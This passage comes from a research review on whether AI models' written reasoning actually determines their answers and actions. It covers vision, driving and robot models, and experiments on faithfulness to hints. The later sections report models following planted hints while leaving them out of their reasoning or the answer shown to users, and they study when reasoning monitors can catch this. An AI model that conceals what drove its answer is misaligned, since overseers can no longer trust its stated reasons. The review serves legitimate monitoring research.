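The same logic applies to sound. If a model's audio encoder loses a speaker's tone of voice, reasoning about the words can't restore it.

The paper's title overstates the case, though, because in most of these models the image vectors remain in the input while the model writes, so it can use them at every step. But it may use them less and less. Lv and colleagues found that attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL declined steadily as the model reasoned, which is one way long reasoning could do harm.

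Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested which visual judgments need written reasoning at all. They gave four models simple tasks with reasoning turned off:

- naming the colour of an outlined shape
- saying which side of a picture has more dots
- saying where one object is relative to another
- identifying a partly hidden shape

Each model's average accuracy was between 87% and 91%. Xu and colleagues then combined these demands by asking which side of a picture had more red circles among partly hidden shapes of several colours. The models averaged 58.6% without reasoning and 75.5% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

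This fits the working-memory argument better than the idea that writing resolves ambiguous perceptions. The models could usually make each judgment without writing, but needed to write when they had to make several and combine them. When Xu and colleagues forced answers at different points in the reasoning, the model could not consistently give the correct answer at the start but became able to along the way, often before it stopped reasoning.

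The effect of reasoning varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 66.5% to 94.0%, while Gemma-4-12B fell from 57.5% to 54.5%. Gemma reached the length limit without giving an answer in 42% of its runs, which may be why it did worse, but Xu and colleagues didn't establish this.

They also trained a detector to read the models' internal states and stop the reasoning once a correct answer seemed available. On MMStar and RealWorldQA, two benchmarks of more general visual questions, this shortened the reasoning by 79.1% and 74.5% and raised average accuracy by about three points on both. Most of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, and some of it probably lowered accuracy. Part of the gain, though, may come from runs that would otherwise have reached the limit without giving an answer.

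Some newer models can also crop or zoom into an image while they reason. Gao and colleagues object that such models still reason in text. But a closer view can supply detail that the encoder missed the first time, which writing more text cannot do. It would help with small print in a photograph, but not with detail hidden by fog.

### Questions on which people disagree

When people disagree about a question, researchers can compare a model's answers with the spread of human opinion. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) used questions with answers from 100 people each. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People might disagree, for instance, about whether "a man is holding a guitar" implies that he is a musician.

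Seven open reasoning models wrote reasoning for each question. Chen and colleagues then gave each model's reasoning to every other model and recorded the probabilities that the model reading it assigned to the options. They compared these probabilities with the human answers in three ways. Accuracy is how often the model's top option was also the most popular among people. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each option, and is zero when they match. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ranking of the options matched people's.

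The seven writers and seven readers made 49 combinations. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between combinations came from the text and how much came from the model reading it. The rest came from particular pairings of text and reader. The table shows the results for the two sets of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI.

| Measure | MNLI: text | MNLI: reader | SNLI: text | SNLI: reader |
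|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Distance from human opinion | 8.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Ranking of options | 13.1% | 71.1% | 3.3% | 81.7% |

The text almost completely determined a combination's accuracy, while the reader had far more influence on the rest of the distribution. The reader's own tendencies account for over 80% of the ranking only on SNLI, although the paper's summary gives the figure without that limit.

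The 99% figure is a share of the differences between combinations, and those differences were small. The models' accuracy on SNLI ranged from 54.5% to 76.6% before reasoning, but only from 75.0% to 77.8% when they read their own reasoning. Models with quite different initial accuracy became almost equally accurate after reading the same text.

Suppose 55 people choose "neither", 35 choose "follows" and 10 choose "contradicts", and the written reasoning concludes "neither". The reasoning can determine the top answer without determining the share each answer gets.

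| Option | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows | 35% | 8% | 2% |
| Contradicts | 10% | 2% | 8% |

Both models choose the most popular answer, so they are equally accurate. But only Model A ranks the other two options as people did, which gives it a rank correlation of 1, compared with 0.5 for Model B. The conclusion includes only one option, without indicating how plausible the others are, so each model estimates that itself.

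Chen and colleagues found support for this explanation when they cut the reasoning short. On MNLI, the text accounted for 38% of the variation in accuracy when the readers had seen eight tenths of it, 65% at nine tenths, and 99.5% at the end, where the conclusion often appears. As in Garcia's experiments with corrupted answer lines, the models may have been adopting a stated answer more than following the argument for it. Repeating the swap with the conclusions removed would help to distinguish these possibilities.

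The reasoning did carry some information about the spread of human opinion, since it brought the reader's probabilities closer to the human ones in nearly every combination. On MNLI, the models' own reasoning brought six of the seven closer to human opinion, even though it made five of them less likely to choose the most popular answer. The large share attributed to the reader may not reflect how it would answer the questions itself, because some models may just put more probability than others on whatever answer the text reaches.

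These results combine questions on which people nearly agreed with questions on which they were divided. They show that written reasoning strongly influences the chosen answer when opinion varies, but they don't show that this influence grows with disagreement.

### Similar arguments, opposite answers

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, studied conflicts between a model's memory and a document it is given. The experiment used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and gave eight models a document with a wrong answer, or distractor. Each model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

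Models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question when the instructions changed. Jeripity Venkata compared the reasoning in 71 such pairs, after removing phrases such as "the document says". The pairs scored 0.784 for similarity, almost as high as pairs with the same answer (0.817) and far above reasoning about unrelated questions (0.140). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other.

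This result can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues' finding that the same text leads different models to the same answer, if the answer depends mostly on a sentence or two near the end. Changing those sentences could reverse the answer but would barely affect a similarity score for the whole text.

The model's stated confidence was a better guide than its argument to whether it would follow the distractor. On the obscure questions, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 38% lower odds of following the distractor, while the subject's fame did not predict the outcome. Confidence was also slightly higher when the model had known the answer before it saw the document (a correlation of 0.134). This resembles the result with blurred images, in that the model followed the supplied words more often when it had little other information.

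Confidence was weakly linked to the answer in six of the eight models, with correlations of −0.16 to −0.23. The other two, both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no overall link because they often followed the document with high confidence even when told to rely on their own knowledge. All the models rated their confidence after reasoning and just before answering, so a low rating may partly reflect a decision to follow the document instead of the doubt that led to that decision.

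## Robots and cars that reason before they act

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and language into robot movements or a driving path. Some write out reasoning first. A driving model might write "slow down for the cyclist ahead" and then produce a path for the next few seconds. Several research groups have edited this text and measured whether the movement changes, which hardly anyone has done for reasoning about still images.

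### How text reaches the movement

How the written reasoning affects movement depends first on how developers have connected the two. In the most direct design, the model writes its reasoning and then generates action tokens, which stand for small movements instead of words. The driving model AutoVLA works this way. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, writes a few sentences about the scene and then generates its next ten movements from the image, the instruction and those sentences.

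Other models use a separate planner to choose the car's path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested two such designs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. The planner then works from the language model's internal states, which carry information from both the camera images and the sentence, so it may be able to choose a path from the image information alone. In ORION, the planner receives a single vector from the language model instead of the text, so the wording can affect the path only through that vector.

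In some designs, the written reasoning can't affect the action. OneVL computes its path from internal reasoning tokens that it generates before the text, and a separate component produces the readable version. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* that corrupting OneVL's text therefore can't affect its path. This holds however hard or ambiguous the scene is, so ambiguity can increase the causal role of written reasoning only in designs where the text can affect the action.

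### When the scene doesn't show the task

Much of the robot evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which an arm handles objects on a table. It has four suites of ten tasks each. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal take place in the same scene, so the image can't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or do one of the nine other tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the robot always puts an object into a basket, and each task has its own scene. A model trained on these tasks can learn which object goes with which scene.

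In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several models an empty instruction and recorded how often they still completed the task.

| Model | Object: instruction | Object: none | Goal: instruction | Goal: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

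All four models needed the instruction far more on LIBERO-Goal. The pattern didn't hold for a fifth model, SmolVLA, which fell from 89.2% to 0% on LIBERO-Object. A scene that reveals the task can let a model do without the instruction, but only if the model has learned to use the scene.

The models' activations reflected the instruction even where it made little difference. A probe on those activations identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy.

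Grant and colleagues also copied internal states from one task into π0.5's action component while the model was looking at a different scene with a different instruction. The model followed the copied task's path in 99.6% of episodes. In tests on a real arm, they moved the target object 10–15 cm and then replayed the states recorded before the move. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. At least in this model, the action component can carry a complete motion plan that overrides both the camera input and the instruction.

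These experiments concern instructions that a person supplies. The closest counterpart for reasoning that a model writes is an experiment on DeepThinkVLA in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* by Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026). They renamed the objects in the instruction, in the model's reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". To pair correct reasoning with a wrong instruction, they gave the model the current image and the right instruction, kept the reasoning it wrote and discarded the movements. They then had the model act on that reasoning together with the wrong instruction. The table shows the results on LIBERO-Goal, with 600 episodes in each row.

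| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The text therefore affects what the arm does, but less than Trinh and colleagues predicted before the experiment. They expected success to come within 5–15 points of the undisturbed rate, but it stayed 38 points below.

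The size of the recovery is hard to interpret exactly, because restoring correct reasoning also removes wrong reasoning, and nobody tested the wrong instruction with no reasoning. The situation is also unusual, because only the reasoning still named the right goal. Normally the instruction names it too, and the reasoning mostly repeats it. The second row of the table is closer to normal use. The instruction was right and the reasoning wrong, and the robot still succeeded about three times in four. Trinh and colleagues looked at five recordings from this condition, and in the two that failed, the arm went for the object named in the altered reasoning.

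In an earlier run across all four suites, the same change to the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. Trinh and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, but it matches the pattern for instructions. Both a person's instructions and the model's own reasoning matter most when the image alone doesn't show what the task is.

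This only partly supports the hypothesis. The stove and everything else on the table are in plain view, so the ambiguity in LIBERO-Goal is about what the robot should do, not what it sees. As with supplied words and ambiguous pictures, the success rates also can't show whether the model gives the text more weight in this suite or has less other information about the goal.

Noisy camera images come closer to perceptual ambiguity. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) added strong random noise to DeepThinkVLA's images and compared its success rates with and without reasoning. The rates differed by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and a further test indicated that any effect was within 5 points in either direction.

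This null result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the noise barely lowered the model's success rate, from 93.0% with clean images to 92.7% with noisy ones. That left almost no extra errors for reasoning to correct. Switching the reasoning off also puts the model in a situation unlike its training, which could hide a small effect or create one.

Pixel changes designed to mislead the model did much more harm, cutting success to 55.8% at one attack strength. Under these attacks, the movements tended to change more when the text changed more (a correlation of 0.44). But the text and the movements both depend on the same altered image, so they could change together without one causing the other.

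### Changing a car's stated reasons

Manalu and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind on cars. They replaced each model's written reasoning, kept the camera images the same, and measured how far the path shifted. As a control, they subtracted the shift caused by paraphrasing the original reasoning. For scale, they also measured the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

The table shows the average shift, in metres, over the whole path. A rewritten decision might be to pass a stopped truck on the other side. The results for ORION come from DriveLM, a set of 799 ordinary city scenes, and the others come from 349 recorded driving events.

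| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with wrong text. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length also shifted its path by 0.44 metres, more than any change of content did. AutoVLA seems to depend on having some normal-looking text in that position, but only to a limited extent on the decision in it. This is surprising because AutoVLA's design gives the text the most direct route to the movement. A model's design sets an upper limit on how much the text can affect the movement, but the actual effect can be far smaller.

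Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse. Deleting its sentence made almost no more difference than paraphrasing it, while a wrong decision moved the path 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did. The model evidently doesn't need the sentence to drive, but a wrong one can still mislead it. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture and lacks only the final reinforcement learning, yet it reacted much less to a decision from another scene. So training can change how closely a path follows the text even when the architecture stays the same.

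Manalu and colleagues describe the connection as weak. Blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, though, because it removes nearly all the car's information about the road. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, which could put a car partly into the next lane if the shift was sideways. The averages also combine all scenes, so they don't show whether a few difficult scenes account for most of the movement, as the hypothesis would predict.

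Manalu and colleagues then checked whether the unedited text at least describes the path. For scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right, they noted which side the path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than a coin toss would. Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 scenes, and AutoVLA's in 187 of 202 on DriveLM.

The test may be too strict for the Alpamayo models, because the paper's examples are small sideways nudges around an obstacle, and a bend in the road could easily shift the path more than a nudge does. Even so, the results show that a path can match the written decision without depending much on it. AutoVLA's path nearly always agrees with its stated direction but changes little when someone rewrites the decision, probably because the text and the path both follow from the same images and driving command. Alpamayo-1.5's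 path changes more after a rewrite but often disagrees with the direction originally stated.

Manalu and colleagues changed the images instead of the text and found a similar result. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

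Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger separation between written reasoning and driving in *CausalDriveBench*. They replaced two driving models' reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and also blocked different parts of the input. Alpamayo-1.5's path never changed. OpenREAD kept the same path whenever it could see the scene, and its text influenced the path only when the researchers removed its vision.

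OpenREAD behaved as you would expect if a model used its text when the images gave it no information. However, the test used a single scene, and a car with no vision is a much more extreme case than a car in fog. One scene also can't disprove the average shift that Manalu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, because it may have been one of the scenes in which the path didn't change.

### Rare and difficult scenes

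Ordinary driving data contain few situations in which reasoning should matter. Wagner and colleagues report that driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, the dataset behind DriveLM. They therefore collected KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes with road closures, accidents, construction zones, darkness, bad weather and high-speed overtaking. If written reasoning matters more when driving is difficult, the effect should appear in these scenes.

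The path often didn't match the text. For each scene, Wagner and colleagues used a classifier to extract the steering and acceleration that a model announced, and compared them with its path. In 50–97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one announced action didn't match. By the less strict measure of individual actions, 50–77% matched. Alpamayo 2, the best driver of the ten models, carried out everything it announced in only 14% of scenes.

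Wagner and colleagues also removed the written reasoning, because disagreement alone doesn't show that it has no influence. They scored paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

None of the three models drove worse without its text. Wagner and colleagues also increased the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' writing until their reasoning was nonsense. The paths remained largely sensible, and their scores fell much less than their agreement with the text did. Like Manalu and colleagues' deletion test, this suggests that the Alpamayo planner gets most of the information it needs directly from the images.

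The hypothesis predicts more reliance on reasoning than this, but the result doesn't rule it out. Wagner and colleagues didn't run the same tests on ordinary scenes, such as an empty road, where reliance might be even lower. The average scores could also hide changes in individual paths. And a rare scene isn't necessarily ambiguous, since a closed lane with a row of bright barriers is unusual but easy to see.

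Wagner and colleagues used a simple physical simulation of a car to convert the actions each model described in its text into a path. For eight of the ten models, this path scored higher than the model's own. AutoVLA's average score rose from 3.13 to 3.90. The two Alpamayo models did better with their own paths. So a driving model can write down a better plan than the one it carries out. Some developers may therefore want to make the car follow its text, or check the text against the path while driving, but following the text would have worsened the driving of the Alpamayo models, which were the two best.

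### Better driving with reasoning

Other research seems to support the hypothesis. In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted driving scenes into three levels by whether the car was near the edge of the road and whether other road users might affect its decision. They trained two sizes of an open vision-language model to drive with and without reasoning. The models drove better without reasoning in the simplest scenes, but better with it at the two higher levels.

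Luo and colleagues then trained a model, AdaThinkDrive, to choose when to reason in writing. It wrote reasoning in 96% of the most complex scenes and skipped it in 84% of the simplest. Its driving score was 90.3 out of 100, compared with 88.9 for a model that always reasoned and 88.3 for one that never did.

The percentages partly reflect the researchers' own view of where reasoning belongs, because the training reward by default favoured reasoning in scenes their rules labelled complex and direct answers in the rest. The model could overturn a label only if the other way of responding scored higher on average, scored above 0.9 out of 1, and was the one it used more often.

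AdaThinkDrive's driving gain comes only partly from choosing well when to reason. In the simplest scenes, it usually skipped reasoning, yet it scored 2.2 points more than the model that never reasoned. In the most complex scenes, it nearly always reasoned, yet it scored 2.0 points more than the model that always did. In both cases it reasoned about as often as the model it beat, so the gap probably comes from something else in their training.

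Luo and colleagues didn't edit the reasoning, so they can't tell whether the path depends on its content. The model might drive better because it learned more about traffic from examples with explanations, or because the extra tokens give it more computation.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, measured how much reasoning helped one driving model at three stages of training. On choosing a navigation command, such as which way to turn, reasoning raised the weakest version's score from 63.7 to 68.9 out of 100, but lowered the scores of the two stronger versions by just over a point. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a task is hard for the model.

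The researchers then changed the reasoning of one of the stronger versions. In one test, they gave it the same unsuitable text in every scene. In another, they kept its own text but randomly reversed the directions in it. The model chose a command in one task and drew a path to a target in another.

| Written reasoning | Score for commands | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1 | 1.83 m |
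| Unsuitable text | 11.8 | 2.00 m |
| Directions reversed | 16.8 | 1.88 m |

The commands followed the text almost completely, even though this version chose slightly better commands without reasoning (73.5). Written reasoning can therefore strongly influence a model's output without improving it. This is also the clearest evidence in driving against the view that models ignore their text. The reasoning may already state a short command such as "left", and the model may just copy it, much as small models copied final answer lines in Garcia's experiments.

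The paths hardly got worse. A path consists of exact positions, which a sentence about turning left doesn't supply, so the model probably has to take them from the images. The path errors may also understate the text's influence, because Lin and colleagues measured the distance from the correct path, and the text could change the model's path without changing that distance much. But a second measure also shows that the text matters much less for paths than for commands. Replacing the reasoning with blank padding made the correct command about six times less likely on average, but the correct path only about 1.1 times less likely.

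Lin and colleagues tested only one version in this way, so it is unknown whether the weakest version, which gained the most from reasoning, also followed that reasoning most closely.

They also trained models to act first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation couldn't influence the action. The driving model's score for commands rose to 74.5, higher than both the version that reasoned first and the one without reasoning. On a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, a robot model succeeded 67.1% of the time when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it explained afterwards. Another team had reported 62.0% for an earlier version without reasoning. Learning to write explanations evidently improved these models' actions, even though the actions didn't depend on the explanations.

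## When a model must write in order to use a hint

Most of the experiments described so far changed a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer or action changed accordingly. In hint experiments, researchers instead add a hint to the question that points to a wrong answer. They then record whether the model gives that answer and whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

A model can copy the answer directly from a hint such as "the answer is B". But if the hint gives the answer as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, the model has to calculate the remainder first. If it can do so only in writing, it can't use the hint to reach that answer without leaving evidence in the text.

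### Hints that only need copying

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary in *Reasoning for No Reason*, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with and without one of six kinds of hint. Some hints seemed intended to help, such as one saying that a Stanford professor had chosen A, while others gave an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

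The hints point to wrong answers because, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains, a model that gave a correct hinted answer might have known it without the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested similar hints on 12 open models. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic team's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed.

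How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. For the professor hint, Sonnet counted 53.9% of cases as acknowledged, while a method that began with a keyword search counted 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, but Sonnet counted a mention only if the reasoning depended on it. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but in almost half the cases they didn't present it as a reason for their answer.

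### What an unmentioned hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following responses would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. For hints in the question's metadata, generating more responses made little difference.

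The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one mention even if no single response becomes more informative. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. Someone who reads only one response would see no mention of it 87% of the time.

Written reasoning can also affect the answer without mentioning the hint. The pasting experiment in *Thought Branches* used reasoning from 40 MMLU questions that never mentioned the hint, so a reader couldn't have learned from it that there was one. When the hint was removed from the question, the model gave the hinted answer more often as more of this reasoning was pasted in. The effect usually built up gradually instead of coming from one sentence. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

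### Hints that take working out

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) compared plain hints with hints that require computation. They repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. For each model, they chose 60 GPQA questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts.

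The plain hints gave the answer directly. A computed hint might instead give it as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

Dhoot and Hao measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. For plain hints, this excess ranged from 0.03 in GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 120B to 0.38 in GPT-5.5. For computed hints, the largest excess was 0.05, in Qwen3-32B. When models used a computed hint, they wrote out the working.

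However, the models rarely followed computed hints, whether or not they said so. The low figures therefore mainly reflect how little these hints influenced the models, and there are few cases in which to check whether the models would have disclosed using them. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that a model may have been unable to work out the hint or just less inclined to use it. Inability is unlikely, because in their other tests nearly every model could work out nearly every hint with written reasoning.

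The judge also checked whether the model attributed its answer to the hint when the hint was plain, but whether it worked out the hint in its reasoning when the hint had to be computed. A model that did the calculation and then gave another reason for its answer could count as open under the standard for computed hints but not under the one for plain hints.

How often a model follows hints is also a poor predictor of how often it mentions them. Gemini 3 Flash followed plain hints most often, but its rate of failing to mention them was in the middle of the range. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of failing to mention them but followed them only moderately often.

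### Measuring the need to write

To find out whether a model needs writing to use a particular hint, Dhoot and Hao asked it to work out the hint under two conditions:

need = (accuracy with written reasoning) − (accuracy when answering at once)

The hint (381 × 350) mod 4 points to C, because the product, 133,350, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. In a made-up example, one model works out such hints 98% of the time with written reasoning and 28% of the time without it, which is little better than guessing among four letters, so its need is 0.70. Another model gets 98% with reasoning and 95% answering immediately, so its need is 0.03. The same hint can therefore require writing from one model and not from another. The measure covers only what a model can do, so it doesn't show whether the model will follow the hint.

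Dhoot and Hao tested five families of hint, each at three levels of difficulty. Models differed widely in which hints they could use without writing. Almost all could solve short elimination puzzles this way, such as one where A is ruled out and the answer's position is odd, which leaves C. OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, however, needed to write. Most models also needed to write for large multiplications, though Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Newer models can generally do more without writing, so a hint that requires writing today may not require it for long.

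The need to write also didn't rise steadily with the intended difficulty. Within each family, models did about equally well at all three levels when they had to answer immediately. For multiplication, this may be because the harder levels add digits, while the remainder after dividing the product by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, 81 leaves a remainder of 1 and 50 leaves 2, and 1 × 2 = 2. This shortcut is just as quick for the hardest example, 42,098 × 4,657, which also gives 2. Longer numbers therefore won't be much harder for a model that has learned it.

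Another family of hints has no such obvious shortcut. One hint starts with 3 and repeats a step three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. This gives 70, then 5, then 42, and 42 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Each step needs the previous result, as in the working-memory argument. The need to write may still not grow with more repetitions, because a model that already has to guess after three can't do much worse after eight.

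Some models, especially OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, also failed to give any answer when told to respond immediately. The main results exclude these attempts, and counting them as errors increases the two models' apparent need for written reasoning. Some of that increase may come from models being unused to answering without reasoning. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash's need became negative because it often ran out of space while reasoning about the eight-repetition hints.

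### Having to write and tending to write

The measure helps to distinguish cases where a model needs to write about a hint in order to use it from cases where it only tends to. Korbak and colleagues drew this distinction, and they point out that existing tests of whether reasoning reports what influenced an answer don't capture it. A model that mentions a hint in these tests may have needed to write about it or may have done so out of habit.

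Dhoot and Hao found little or no relationship between whether a model needed to write to work out a hint and how often it used the hint silently. For every combination of model and hint, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it was below 30%. Even when models could work out the hint at once, they mostly wrote out the working anyway, so need isn't the only reason they write.

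This weakens the explanation of the main result. GPT-5.5 can do the large multiplications without writing, yet it was the model that most often left plain hints out of its writing. If the need to write explained the whole difference between plain and computed hints, GPT-5.5 would treat a computed hint it can solve silently much like a plain one. Something else about computed hints seems to encourage writing. Perhaps they look like exercises, which models have learned to work through step by step. The models seldom followed computed hints, though, so some of these rates probably rest on few cases.

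Training can change how often a model follows hints and how often it leaves them unmentioned. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* reports tests of OLMo 3 after each of four training stages, using plain hints on 100 questions with 20 responses to each. After its initial training on text, the model followed about one hint in ten. After training on example responses, it followed nearly twice as many and left the hint unmentioned in 43% of those cases, the lowest share of any stage. That share rose above half after the next stage, which trained the model on people's or models' preferences between responses. It stayed about the same after the final stage, reinforcement learning, although the model followed fewer hints.

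Before the later stages, hints often went unmentioned mostly because of format. The untrained model often rambled without discussing the metadata that contained the hint. The other changes are harder to dismiss, but they come from one model family and one kind of hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows a similar effect within reinforcement learning. A model learned to solve arithmetic problems that came with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could score about 75% by following them. Over ordinary training, it came to follow wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods made it mention them substantially more often. The task was the same each time, so the difference came from what the model had learned to write.

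Models may also mention a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained the keywords in 93% of cases, and its answers never did. The figures in the first two rows of the table are probably somewhat too high, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use without referring to the hint. But that wouldn't explain such a large gap between the reasoning and the answers.

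### Harder questions and harder hints

The Anthropic team also found that models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on MMLU, the easier benchmark. The questions were harder on GPQA, but the hints were just as easy to use. Dhoot and Hao used only GPQA and made the hints harder, and their models were more open about using them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies varied different kinds of difficulty.

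A plain hint can turn a hard question into an easy one, because the model can copy the answer without solving anything. So a model's low accuracy on the original question without written reasoning doesn't show that it has to write to use the hint. Similarly, the models in Bürger and colleagues' medical task needed to write to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could influence that diagnosis without any writing.

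This explains why harder questions needn't make models more open about hints, but not why models were less open on them. When a model has no firm answer of its own, a hint may change its answer more easily, without the model discussing the hint in its reasoning. Chance may also account for more of the switches on hard questions, where a model's answer varies more from run to run. Young used the same two benchmarks, but the published acknowledgement rates combine them, so they can't show whether the two differ.

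*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) varied the difficulty of both the problems and the hints. It tested two older models on 100 problems from each of three mathematics collections: MATH-500, GSM-Hard (grade-school problems made harder) and the AIME competition. Each hint, attributed to a professor, was either a number or an unsolved expression with two or four operators. The table shows how often the models mentioned a wrong hint.

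| Model and problems | Accuracy without a hint | Number | Two operators | Four operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 68% | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, AIME | 18% | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Hard | 68% | 63% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, AIME | 68% | 26% | 69% | 75% |

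In every row, the models mentioned the hint more often as it became harder to use. They didn't consistently do so as the problems became harder. Gemini was about equally accurate on GSM-Hard and AIME, but mentioned the hints less often on AIME. These rates cover all responses in the required format, including those that rejected the hint, so they aren't comparable with the Anthropic team's or Young's. Gemini's 26% comes from only 35 responses, because the rest didn't follow the format.

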